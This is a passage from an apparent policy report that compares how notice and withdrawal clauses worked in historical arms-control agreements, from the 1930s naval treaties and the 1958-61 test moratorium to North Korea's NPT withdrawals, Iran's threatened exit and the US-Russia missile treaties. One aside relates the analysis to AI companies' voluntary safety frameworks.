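Britain spent most of the first year deciding what to do. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) describes how the Treasury resisted naval spending in the summer of 1934. The Admiralty withdrew its construction plans that July, expecting Japan to be so intransigent in the coming talks that ministers would have to approve the plans later. In November 1935 an official committee recommended building seven battleships, four aircraft carriers and twenty cruisers, and raising the annual construction budget from £11 million to more than £36 million by 1939. By then nobody in the cabinet questioned the need to rearm. The government published the programme on 3 March 1936, fourteen months after Japan's notice and ten months before the treaty expired.

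Japan was only part of the reason. In June 1935 Britain had agreed that Germany could build a fleet 35 per cent as large as its own, and the invasion of Abyssinia that October had made Italy a third potential enemy. Hall reports, however, that the committee left war with Italy out of its plans and concentrated on the collapse of the naval ratios and Britain's weak air deterrent. The notice therefore helped the Admiralty's case, although Britain would probably have built new battleships without it.

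The United States had less to decide because Congress had authorised the navy to build up to its treaty limits in March 1934, nine months before Japan gave notice, and President Roosevelt was already enlarging the fleet. After Japan walked out of the London conference in January 1936, the naval journalist Hector Bywater wrote that its departure had made completion of the American programme inevitable, according to Papers Past's *The Withdrawal*.

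The two-year notice period kept Japan from gaining a head start when it left the treaty, although leaving did allow it to build a larger ship. Britain laid down the battleships *King George V* and *Prince of Wales* on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired. The United States laid down the *North Carolina* on 27 October, and Japan laid down the *Yamato* on 4 November, according to WW2DB's *4 Nov 1937*. The *King George V* was in service by the end of 1940, the *North Carolina* in April 1941 and the *Yamato* that December.

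### Why the London conference did not keep Japan in

The conference opened on 9 December 1935, twenty days before the deadline in Article XXIII. Japan wanted a "common upper limit", a single maximum fleet size for every power. Since the United States could concentrate its whole fleet in the Pacific, Japan could argue that it needed a fleet of equal size to be equally secure.

Norman Davis, the head of the American delegation, replied that equal fleets would not give equal security, because a country's safety also depended on its distance from other powers, its coastline, its army and air force, and the number of remote possessions it had to defend (*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*). With a fleet as large as the American one, Japan would have far more than it needed to protect its own waters. Both sides said they wanted equal security, but the same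 fleet could defend Japan or dominate the western Pacific, so no number of ships would have reassured both governments.

To avoid the question of numbers, Britain proposed to drop the formal ratios, recognise that all the powers had equal status, and let each "voluntarily" declare a building programme. British officials expected the declared programmes to preserve roughly the existing balance, and one called a related proposal "political camouflage". Japan rejected the declarations on 18 October 1935. Five days later, according to Hall, the British cabinet decided to call the conference anyway. The treaties required one, and ministers wanted the blame for its failure to fall on Japan, Italy and France. They also hoped to save some limits on the size of individual ships.

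Japan left on 15 January 1936, after the other delegations had again rejected its proposal. Those that stayed produced a weaker treaty, which Britain, the United States and France signed on 25 March. It limited the size and guns of individual ships but not the number a country could build. Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, told the Senate that only Britain and the United States had been willing to continue the old ratios. The new treaty restored some of the old one's warning by requiring the parties to share the details of each ship before laying its keel. Japan never joined, so this requirement did not apply to the navy that most worried Britain and the United States.

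The new treaty set a gun limit of 14 inches, which would rise to 16 if Japan did not accept it by April 1937. Hull recorded in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)* that the British were still pressing Japan to accept in 1937. Japan refused. The United States put 16-inch guns on its new battleships, but Britain had already committed itself to 14-inch guns. The two years of notice had given Britain time to start building, but it had based its designs partly on the hope of an agreement with Japan.

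### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

Like the AI companies' framework promises, the moratorium on nuclear tests consisted of separate public statements rather than a treaty, and each side could change its own. On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for one year from the start of negotiations on a test ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Geneva on 31 October. A week later, Eisenhower (1958) complained in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that Soviet tests were continuing. The United States kept its suspension anyway, and the Soviet tests soon stopped.

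In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their promises not to test to the end of the year. *Time* reported that the Soviet Union had announced it would not test again until somebody else did. Eisenhower then let the American promise lapse. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* of 29 December, he declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would announce any resumption in advance. He did not say how far in advance, so an hour's notice would have met this commitment. He also said that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue.

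Neither side tested for another twenty months. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August 1961, the Soviet news agency TASS broadcast that the Soviet Union was resuming tests. American intelligence learned of the announcement shortly beforehand, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, and the White House replied about two hours after the broadcast. That same week, the American negotiator in Geneva had offered new proposals for a test ban. The Soviet Union exploded the first bomb of the new series on 1 September at Semipalatinsk in Central Asia, according to Realtime1960s' *Soviets Resume Testing of Nuclear Weapons*.

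President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked Khrushchev to stop testing in the atmosphere, without success. On 5 September Kennedy ordered underground tests to resume, and the first took place in Nevada on 15 September, sixteen days after the TASS broadcast. By then the United States had announced ten Soviet tests, three of them in the megaton range, according to a White House statement in the archive of The American Presidency Project. The first American test in the atmosphere followed over the Pacific on 25 April 1962, 238 days after the broadcast. Before that test, the Soviet Union had fired two bombs with estimated yields of thirty and fifty megatons, according to an official American chronology in the archive of the human rights organisation ICAAD.

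The United States could have acted in fewer than 238 days. Kennedy waited until March 1962 to announce the atmospheric tests, partly because he hoped for a treaty and partly because the public feared fallout. He then gave almost eight weeks' warning and offered to cancel the tests if the Soviet Union signed a test ban.

### How long the Soviet Union had been preparing

The White House claimed on 15 September that the Soviet Union had resumed testing "without warning but after a great deal of preparation". The accusation came from a rival, but the pace of the Soviet tests supports it, since a government can hardly assemble ten bombs and the instruments to measure them in two weeks. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev told weapons scientists on 10 July 1961 that tests would resume that autumn. If his memory of the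 date is right, Khrushchev had decided at least seven weeks before the announcement. The Soviet Union was still negotiating in Geneva that summer, and *Time* noted that Khrushchev had vowed for months not to be the first to resume.

American intelligence agencies examined Soviet motives a week after the broadcast. According to the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), they believed the Soviet Union had shown no interest in a test ban since early spring. They thought its leaders had probably expected the United States to resume testing first and take the blame, but by July or August that no longer seemed likely. The agencies also saw growing technical reasons to test, the most urgent being work on missile defences. They could not say whether the Soviet Union had tested in secret during the moratorium.

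The United States had been preparing too. Its laboratories had kept designing weapons, as Eisenhower had said they would, and Kennedy was already studying whether to resume tests, according to an official history in the ICAAD archive. This probably helps explain why the underground tests began so quickly. Kennedy nevertheless argued in March 1962 that a free society was at a disadvantage in a moratorium. He said it could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never take place, or hold large laboratories on alert in case another country broke its word.

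### The Limited Test Ban Treaty and the policy of staying ready

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Its supreme-interests clause lets a party withdraw after giving all the others three months' notice. Unlike the later Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, it does not require a party to name the events that led it to withdraw.

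Three months' notice would not have been long enough for the United States in 1961. If the clause had applied to that year's atmospheric tests and the Soviet Union had given notice on 30 August, it could have begun testing on 30 November. An American atmospheric test on 25 April 1962 would still have come 146 days later.

The American government dealt with the shortfall by reducing its response time. In July 1963 Kennedy warned Americans that another country might secretly prepare for a sudden withdrawal, and promised that the United States would stay ready to resume every kind of test. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, supported the treaty on condition that the country adopted four safeguards: an active programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better detection of foreign tests. Kennedy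 accepted these before the Senate approved the treaty in September. For years afterwards the United States maintained a base for atmospheric tests on Johnston Island in the Pacific.

The treaty also eased the staffing problem that Kennedy had described in 1962. It left underground tests lawful, so weapons scientists had regular work instead of waiting on standby. When both sides are ready to answer a breakout, leaving first is less rewarding, but the same readiness lets either side leave at short notice.

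### Warning, preparation and response compared

| | Washington Naval Treaty | Test moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the restricted activity could begin | Two years | Less than two days |
| Preparation before the limit ended | Battleship designs from 1934; reported gun tests by December 1936 | A decision by 10 July 1961, on Sakharov's account |
| When rivals began the same activity | 1 January 1937, ten months before Japan | 15 September 1961 underground; 25 April 1962 in the atmosphere |
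| Obligation to negotiate after notice | A conference within a year | None |

Preparation was hard to detect in both cases, and a longer notice period would not have changed that. Japan kept its guns secret through two years of notice and for seven years afterwards. The naval treaty forbade the slow and visible step, laying a keel, until the same day for everyone. A battleship took about four years to build, so a rival ready to start on that day could not fall far behind. The moratorium restricted only the explosion, the last and quickest step. The Soviet Union could do everything else beforehand without breaking its promise, and by the time it made the announcement, the United States had almost no time to match it.

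The two cases cannot show how much of this difference came from the notice period. Warships are slow to build and shipyards are easy to watch, so Britain and the United States would have had some time to respond even if Japan had left without notice. Two years' notice of nuclear tests might have led to a new agreement, or it might have given both sides time to prepare larger test series. Japan was also leaving a binding treaty, whereas the Soviet Union was abandoning a promise after the United States had already declared itself free to test.

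Two completed exits also cannot show how often a notice period prevents withdrawal. A government deterred by the delay gives no formal notice, and it may leave little record that it considered leaving.

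## North Korea's two withdrawals from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The exit clause of the Limited Test Ban Treaty became the model for the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later. North Korea is the only state that has used the Non-Proliferation Treaty's clause. It gave notice in March 1993, suspended it in June with one day left in the notice period, and claimed in January 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice.

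### What Article X requires

Under Article X, a party may leave once it concludes that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests in danger, and those events must be connected with what the treaty covers. The party must give all other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice that describes those events. Some recent papers give the period as six months, but the text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), sets three.

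*The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005), by two of the treaty's negotiators, one American and one Russian, traces the withdrawal clause to the test-ban treaty. Britain and the United States had wanted the test-ban clause to list grounds for leaving, such as a violation by another party. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a general formula, partly to avoid any hint that the clause was aimed at China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty kept the general formula but added requirements to state reasons and notify the Security Council. Brazil objected in 1968 that the Council's job was to keep the peace, not to take part in treaty withdrawals. The American delegate replied that the Council should discuss a situation that could affect international peace. Bunn and Timerbaev argue that the three months' notice would give Council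 members time to consult, gather information and negotiate a response.

Withdrawal can also end inspections. Members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Kirgis, 2003) points out that the country's safeguards agreement was to last only as long as it belonged to the treaty. The inspectors' legal right to inspect therefore ends with the notice period.

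### The first notice, March to June 1993

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, nearly five years late. It declared less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it claimed to have separated from reactor fuel in a single operation, but the IAEA's analyses indicated several. American satellite images also showed two undeclared buildings, apparently for nuclear waste, which North Korea had tried to disguise by planting trees. The agency demanded a special inspection of both, and its Board of Governors endorsed the demand on 25 February 1993. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) gives a detailed account.

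North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March, to take effect on 12 June. It cited an American and South Korean military exercise and the inspectors' "lack of impartiality" as the extraordinary events justifying its withdrawal. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The Council did not invite North Korea to comply until 11 May, day 60 of the 92-day notice period. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Pakistan abstained. According to Bunn and Timerbaev, China would not support anything stronger. North Korea ignored the invitation.

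According to the *Joint Statement* (1993) that ended the crisis, the American and North Korean talks in New York began on 2 June, ten days before the withdrawal was due. Robert Gallucci led the American delegation and Kang Sok-ju led the North Korean one. Kenneth Quinones, a State Department official who took part, recalls that in the first week both sides read out prepared positions instead of negotiating (Quinones (2008), in *VOA Note #12*). On 7 June he met two North Korean diplomats in a bagel shop. The next day one of them, Li Yong-ho, asked for a joint statement and warned that his delegation would otherwise go home. The United States had never issued one with North Korea. By the night of 9 June, Quinones had offered a promise not to use force, in words taken from the UN Charter, and Li had offered to keep North Korea in the treaty while negotiations continued.

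On 10 June Kang pressed for more. *VOA Note #13* (Quinones, 2008) describes this as his usual method of running down the clock in the hope that the other side would give way. Gallucci did not give way, and on 11 June the Americans still wanted North Korea to promise to remain a member. Li suggested that it "suspend" its withdrawal instead, and Gallucci accepted. In the *Joint Statement*, North Korea decided "unilaterally to suspend as long as it considers necessary the effectuation of its withdrawal".

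### What North Korea gained from the deadline

The deadline certainly determined the timing of the talks, since real bargaining began only five days before it. American officials feared that if North Korea left the treaty, other states would follow. They would probably have had to negotiate over the plutonium eventually, but without the deadline they would have had less reason to accept a joint statement that week.

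The United States conceded little by giving the assurances in the statement. Quinones notes that it had already promised all members of the treaty not to strike them first with nuclear weapons. At the time, *Reprieve but not a pardon*, an article in *Arms Control Today*, welcomed the pause because it allowed more time to bring North Korea into compliance.

In a memorandum of April 1994, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Dated 20 April 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994), North Korea claimed a "unique status" under the treaty. It argued that its safeguards agreement had been "as good as suspended" since 12 June 1993, and that it therefore only had to let inspectors maintain their equipment and check that nobody had diverted material since their last full inspection. In March 1994 it had refused to let them take some of the samples they wanted at its plutonium plant.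 The IAEA's governing bodies rejected the claim, and its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, later called it "legally untenable", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003). The memorandum quotes an American official, Thomas Hubbard, as telling North Korea that his government "understands" its unique status. If the quotation is accurate, the United States had weakened the IAEA's position for the sake of the talks.

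North Korea won much more in October 1994, when there was no deadline. That May it had hastily unloaded the fuel from its reactor, which made it almost impossible to work out how much plutonium it had produced. The United States proposed sanctions, and former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang to negotiate. Under the resulting Agreed Framework, North Korea would freeze its existing nuclear programme and receive fuel oil and two modern power reactors, at an estimated cost of $4 billion. American critics complained that it was being paid to stop something it should never have started. Fischer adds that none of them had a credible alternative. The threat of more plutonium seems to explain this bargain better than the threat to leave the treaty, although North Korea could still make both threats.

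### The second withdrawal, January 2003

In late 2002, the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, fuel oil shipments to the country stopped, and the Agreed Framework collapsed. In December, North Korea cut the IAEA's seals and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003, it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. It declared that it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons" (PBS NewsHour, *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty*, 2003), much as Japan had disclaimed naval ambitions in 1934.

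North Korea argued that it had served all but one day of the required three months' notice when it paused its withdrawal in 1993 (Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*). Bunn and Timerbaev count 89 days served, treating three months as 90 days. By the calendar, 91 of the 92 days had passed.

The 1993 wording gives this argument some support, because North Korea suspended the "effectuation" of its withdrawal without taking back the notice, and the United States accepted that language. A very literal reader could add that the March 1993 notice came well over three months before January 2003. But North Korea owed notice to every party to the treaty, and the United States could not waive it for the others. The treaty had 153 members in 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Halts Pullout From Nuclear Treaty* (1993). The Vienna Convention doesn't support the argument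 either, since it lets a state revoke a notice but has no rule for pausing the notice period and resuming it.

Bunn and Timerbaev also object to North Korea's statement of reasons. In 2003 North Korea complained that President Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and was planning a pre-emptive strike, neither of which appeared in the 1993 notice. The two argue that relying on these new reasons required a new notice, and that without them North Korea had only its 1993 reasons, which they think were inadequate even then. This seems right, because the other parties and the Council cannot assess reasons they have not yet received. North Korea's reading would also let any state serve all but one day of its notice period and then remain one day from withdrawal indefinitely.

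The effect of defective notice is less clear. Kirgis, writing two weeks after the announcement, observed that Article X is worded as a promise to give three months' notice, not as a condition of leaving, so breaking the promise might not void the withdrawal. The table sets out the main possibilities.

| View of the 2003 announcement | When North Korea left |
|---|---|
| The days served in 1993 still counted | 11 January 2003 |
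| Notice was only a promise, which North Korea broke | At once, but it owed reparation to any state harmed |
| The announcement was a new notice | 10 April 2003 |
| Its reasons never satisfied Article X | It did not leave |

### How its status stayed unresolved

Most observers expected the withdrawal to take effect on 10 April, according to *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003). But neither the three depositary governments (the United States, Russia and Britain) nor the other parties had issued a statement saying so. The IAEA's Board treated the safeguards agreement as still binding when it referred North Korea to the Security Council on 12 February, by 31 votes to none with Russia and Cuba abstaining. In July 2005 G8 leaders, including Russia's, urged North Korea to return to "full compliance with the NPT", which implied that it was still a member.

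Governments that wanted North Korea to disarm had reason to leave its membership in the treaty ambiguous. Saying it had left would have meant conceding that the treaty no longer barred it from building a bomb, and insisting it was still a member would have raised the question of how they would respond to its breach.

If the January announcement was a new notice, the Security Council had the full three months to respond and made almost no use of them. It passed the agency's report to experts in February and met behind closed doors on 9 April, the day before the period ended. China and Russia had already blocked a critical statement, and the Council's president told reporters only that members were concerned. A longer notice period would probably have made no difference while China and Russia, which both had vetoes, opposed any action.

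A longer notice period could also have helped North Korea prepare. It held about 8,000 spent fuel rods at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, and governments agreed that within months it could extract enough plutonium from them for weapons. With the inspectors gone, it could have done so in secret during the notice period. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

### Proposals to tighten Article X

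Governments proposed several remedies around the time of the treaty's May 2005 review conference. A panel of senior figures appointed by the UN Secretary-General had already proposed that a state should remain responsible after withdrawal for violations it committed as a member. Japan and the United States made similar proposals. General treaty law already makes states responsible for such violations, so the main benefit would have been political, because governments would have committed in advance to pursuing them.

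The European Union wanted states that left the treaty to lose what they had gained from membership. Under its proposal, nuclear facilities and materials developed for peaceful purposes would stay under safeguards after withdrawal. The departing state would also have to freeze anything it had acquired from abroad, so that it could be dismantled or returned. Japan wanted suppliers to write a right of return into their contracts. Requiring returns would work best against a state that depends on imports, but North Korea had built its plutonium-producing reactor itself, and suppliers cannot take back training. Continued safeguards would also require someone to enforce inspections in a country that had just rejected them.

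The United States wanted the Security Council to meet promptly after any withdrawal notice, and the UN panel wanted a notice to trigger immediate verification of the state's compliance. A required meeting would have prevented the delay of 2003, but any permanent member could still veto a decision. The United States also told the conference that withdrawal "remains a sovereign right", which Bunn and Timerbaev consider inconsistent with the conditions US negotiators had written into Article X. Russia was willing to support political measures but opposed any revision of the treaty's text.

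The conference agreed on nothing of substance. In 2009, however, the Security Council undertook in Resolution 1887 to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing. Changing Article X itself would be far harder. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's Board. It then binds only the states that ratify it, so a government considering withdrawal could decline to ratify.

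### Iran's threats to leave

Iran had not given notice by late November 2026, so the three-month notice period had not begun. The United States and Israel had attacked it on 28 February, and members of its parliament responded with a series of withdrawal bills. They submitted one to parliament's Presiding Board in September, according to the state broadcaster (Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026)). UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*, relaying Al Jazeera, later counted ten proposals. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, the chairman of parliament's national security commission, said parliament would pass a bill quickly once the state's leadership had decided to withdraw (TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). In October the foreign ministry had said Iran would keep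 its obligations as long as it remained a member (Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*).

If Iran gave notice on 1 January 2027, the treaty would bind it until 1 April. Its statement of reasons could be stronger than North Korea's, since attacks on its nuclear facilities are more relevant to the treaty than a routine military exercise. Until April it could also lawfully continue to enrich uranium under safeguards. It has already reached 60 per cent, and weapons usually use about 90 per cent. How much the other parties learned during the notice period would depend on whether inspectors could see that material. In October Iran was considering a Russian offer to take custody of it, which would delay any attempt to build a bomb more than any notice clause could.

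Giving three months' notice would be dangerous for Iran. Its adversaries have already shown that they are willing to bomb it, and three months is ample time to do so again. This may be one reason its politicians have threatened withdrawal for months without giving notice, since a threat brings some of the same bargaining power without setting a date. The danger also gives Iran a motive to claim, as North Korea did, that its withdrawal takes effect at once, although Iran has no earlier notice to count towards the three months. If mediators persuaded Iran to stop partway through the notice period, they would need it to revoke the notice outright. After a pause like the one Gallucci accepted, Iran could later claim that it only had to wait out the remaining days.

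## American withdrawals from missile treaties with Russia

The United States has left two missile treaties with Russia under clauses that let a party withdraw on six months' notice if its supreme interests were in jeopardy. It complied with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty until the notice period ended in June 2002. In February 2019 it gave notice under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and suspended its own obligations the same day. Russia suspended its participation in a third treaty, New START, in February 2023 without giving notice.

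### The ABM Treaty: six months' notice, served in full

The ABM Treaty of 1972 prohibited both countries from building a nationwide defence against long-range missiles, or the base for one. The reasoning was that if one side built such a defence, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm it. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, saying he had discussed the matter with President Vladimir Putin at many meetings over many months (*Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, 2001). Putin replied the same day that the decision was a mistake but no surprise, and that it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to penetrate missile defences (*Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, 2001). The White House welcomed his statement within hours (*Response to Russian Statement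 on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal*, 2001).

The United States justified its withdrawal in a note, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces, by citing the pursuit of long-range missiles and weapons of mass destruction by other states and by terrorists. ASIL's *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty* points out that the treaty had no mechanism for reviewing that claim. Russia also had nothing to correct during the six-month notice period, because it had not caused the events cited.

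The United States began preparing before it gave notice. In August 2001, workers started clearing a site at Fort Greely, Alaska, where the Pentagon planned to put five interceptor missiles and a spare silo. On 16 April 2002, four months into the notice period, Boeing awarded a contract of about $60 million for the silos, and the army awarded another for the support buildings (Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Test Site Contracts Awarded*). Both contracts were lawful as long as nobody started building a national defence.

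It is less clear whether digging the silos would have been unlawful. The treaty let each side add a test range by declaring it within 30 days of starting construction, and the Pentagon described the silos as test facilities that could also serve in an emergency. Before the United States gave notice, the physicists Gronlund and Wright disputed that description in *The Alaska Test Bed Fallacy*, pointing out that safety rules barred test launches from Fort Greely because the missiles would fly over land. The Pentagon's missile defence office answered that it could still use the site to study maintenance, communications and the effect of Arctic cold on fuel. Gronlund and Wright replied that those were tasks for a site about to go into service. Russia had already said that it would regard the site as a violation.

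*U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (Boese, 2002) notes that silos built strictly for testing would have been legal under the ABM Treaty. The Pentagon waited anyway, and a spokesman told VOA that construction could not begin until the formal withdrawal. The treaty ended on Thursday 13 June 2002, and officials broke ground that Saturday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Work Starts on 6 Missile Silos in Alaska*. Ronald Kadish, the head of the Missile Defense Agency, also planned to use a ship's radar in an intercept test that summer, which he said the treaty had specifically prohibited (Burns, *Work on missile defense silos will begin June 14*, 2002). The notice period therefore delayed the digging and the radar test, but not the site clearance or the contracts.

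The delay also gave domestic opponents a chance to challenge the exit. On 11 June, two days before the notice period ended, 31 members of the House of Representatives sued Bush, arguing that he needed the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate to end a treaty. A federal judge dismissed the case that December.

### Russia's response and the Moscow Treaty

On 14 June Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have cut each side to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned multiple warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles. Russia owed no notice because START II had never entered into force. Its only obligation was a signatory's general duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose, and it ended that duty with a single statement, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002).

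*Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* (Boese, 2002) describes the declaration as mostly symbolic. But it freed Russia to keep ageing multiple-warhead missiles such as the SS-18, and keeping them was cheaper than building new single-warhead ones. When Russia ratified START II in May 2000, it warned that an American exit from the ABM Treaty would be grounds for leaving START II. The threat did not deter Bush, who was not much concerned about how Russia distributed its warheads among its missiles.

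During the notice period, the two governments negotiated the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, also called the Moscow Treaty, which Bush and Putin signed on 24 May 2002. It committed each country to fewer than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. Russia's lower house of parliament said that the treaty and an accompanying declaration made it possible to "limit the damage" from the American exit (armscontrol.ru's *What was new on STAR Site?*). Bush had already announced cuts to about that level in November 2001, a month before he gave notice, so what Russia gained in the six months was mainly a binding text in place of a unilateral American promise.

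### The INF Treaty: accusations and an ultimatum

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but it let a party test a missile over those distances from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. The United States accused Russia of abusing this exception to develop a cruise missile, the 9M729. According to the American account, which Topychkanov and Davis describe in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament*, Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher over a banned distance, then from a mobile launcher over a permitted one, and the two tests together allowed it to develop a banned weapon. Russia denied this and said the missile's range was below 500 kilometres.

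Russia's main accusation in return was that the Mk 41 launchers at American missile-defence bases in Romania and Poland could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. It also objected to American target missiles and armed drones. The United States replied that the launchers in Europe could fire only defensive interceptors. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, however, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 on land (Dahlgren, 2019, *US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test*). The Pentagon maintained that the European system was different, but the test made Russia's complaint harder to dismiss.

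President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*, 2019). His administration reportedly planned to give formal notice on 4 December (Arms Control Association, *U.S. INF Treaty Termination Strategy Falls Short*). European allies persuaded it to wait, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo instead gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance.

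American and Russian delegations met in Geneva on 15 January 2019. The United States wanted Russia to destroy the missiles and their launchers, and rejected a Russian offer because it could not properly verify what Russia proposed (The Moscow Times' *U.S. Rejects Russian Offer to Save INF Missile Treaty*, 2019). Eight days later, Russia showed foreign observers a launcher and a missile container. The United States and most of its allies refused to attend. Their refusal was reasonable, because displaying a missile does not prove how far it can fly, and the American case rested on tests Russia had already carried out.

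On 2 February the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal and suspended its obligations immediately. *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) explains that the withdrawal relied on the treaty's supreme-interests clause, while the suspension relied on a separate right under customary international law on material breach. Unlike the ABM note, this notice named an event that Russia could in principle reverse, its own non-compliance.

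Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, had argued in December that the treaty could not legally be suspended. That was too broad, since the Vienna Convention allows one party to suspend a bilateral treaty after a material breach by the other. A procedural objection would have been stronger, because under the three-month rule in Article 65, the US suspension could not have begun before 4 March, even if Pompeo's ultimatum counted as notification. But the United States has never ratified the Convention, and no court had authority to decide the matter. Putin announced Russia's suspension on 2 February and signed the order on 4 March.

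### What notice still does after a suspension

After both sides suspended the treaty, neither was guaranteed the other's compliance for the remaining five months of the notice period. Pentagon spokeswoman Michelle Baldanza told VOA that the department had started making missile parts that the treaty had forbidden until 2 February. The White House had authorised research on such missiles in 2017, according to CSIS's *US Will Begin Manufacturing INF-Range GLCM*, but the suspension moved the work from research to production.

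The treaty remained in force until 2 August, so the two governments could still have resumed it by their own decision. After that, they would have needed a new treaty, which in the United States requires the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Baldanza promised that the United States would rescind both its suspension and its withdrawal if Russia complied in time, although she called this unlikely (*US to Test Conventional Ground-Launched Missile Amid INF Withdrawal*).

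Article 72 of the Vienna Convention also requires parties to refrain during a suspension from acts that would obstruct a return to the treaty. The United States acted much as this rule requires in 2019, whether or not it felt legally bound to. Baldanza described the new work as "designed to be reversible", and in March the Pentagon scheduled its first two flight tests for after 2 August (Taheran, *U.S. to Test INF Treaty-Range Missiles*, 2019). The first took place on 18 August, when a cruise missile flew more than 500 kilometres from an island off California, according to DSIAC's *DoD Conducts Ground Launch Cruise Missile Test* (2019). The Tomahawk and its launcher already existed, so the Pentagon could perhaps have tested them sooner, though it may have needed those months to mount them on a trailer.

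Officials met in Vienna in March, Sochi in May and Prague in June. Topychkanov and Davis found no progress at any of the meetings, and the treaty's commission for compliance disputes did not meet in 2019. Russia kept its missiles, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

Russia then promised not to deploy such missiles in any region where the United States had none. NATO dismissed the offer as not credible because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729 (Arms Control Association's *Russia, China Criticize U.S. Missile Test*). CSIS reports that Western officials had counted four 9M729 battalions by January 2019. In August 2025 Russia, which was not required to give notice, announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the promise, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

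### New START: suspension without notice

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections, regular data exchanges and frequent notifications let each side check the other's numbers. The treaty's supreme-interests clause required three months' notice before withdrawal, and the treaty had no provision for suspension.

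Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending New START but not withdrawing from it. Russia stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges but promised to stay within the numerical limits until the treaty expired. It argued that American policy over Ukraine had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which Russia had signed. It also accused the United States of exceeding the limits. Since before 2019, Russia had complained that it could not confirm that the United States had permanently converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 heavy bombers to non-nuclear use.

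Both countries stopped New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in August 2022. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in violation for that refusal and for failing to attend a meeting of the treaty's commission. It later called Russia's suspension of the treaty legally invalid. Over the following months the United States withheld its own data and notifications and revoked Russian inspectors' visas, describing these steps as reversible countermeasures.

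If Russia had given notice of withdrawal from New START on 21 February 2023, the treaty would have ended on 21 May and the United States would have been free to deploy more warheads. By suspending the treaty instead, Russia kept inspectors out of its bases during a war while the limits on American forces stayed in place for almost three more years.

Russia's suspension of New START preserved more of the agreement than withdrawal would have, but it made compliance with the remaining limits harder to verify. In a January 2025 compliance report, the United States judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit during 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly at times. On-site inspections could have reduced that uncertainty. Russia's promise to respect the limits could also end at any time, much like the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61.

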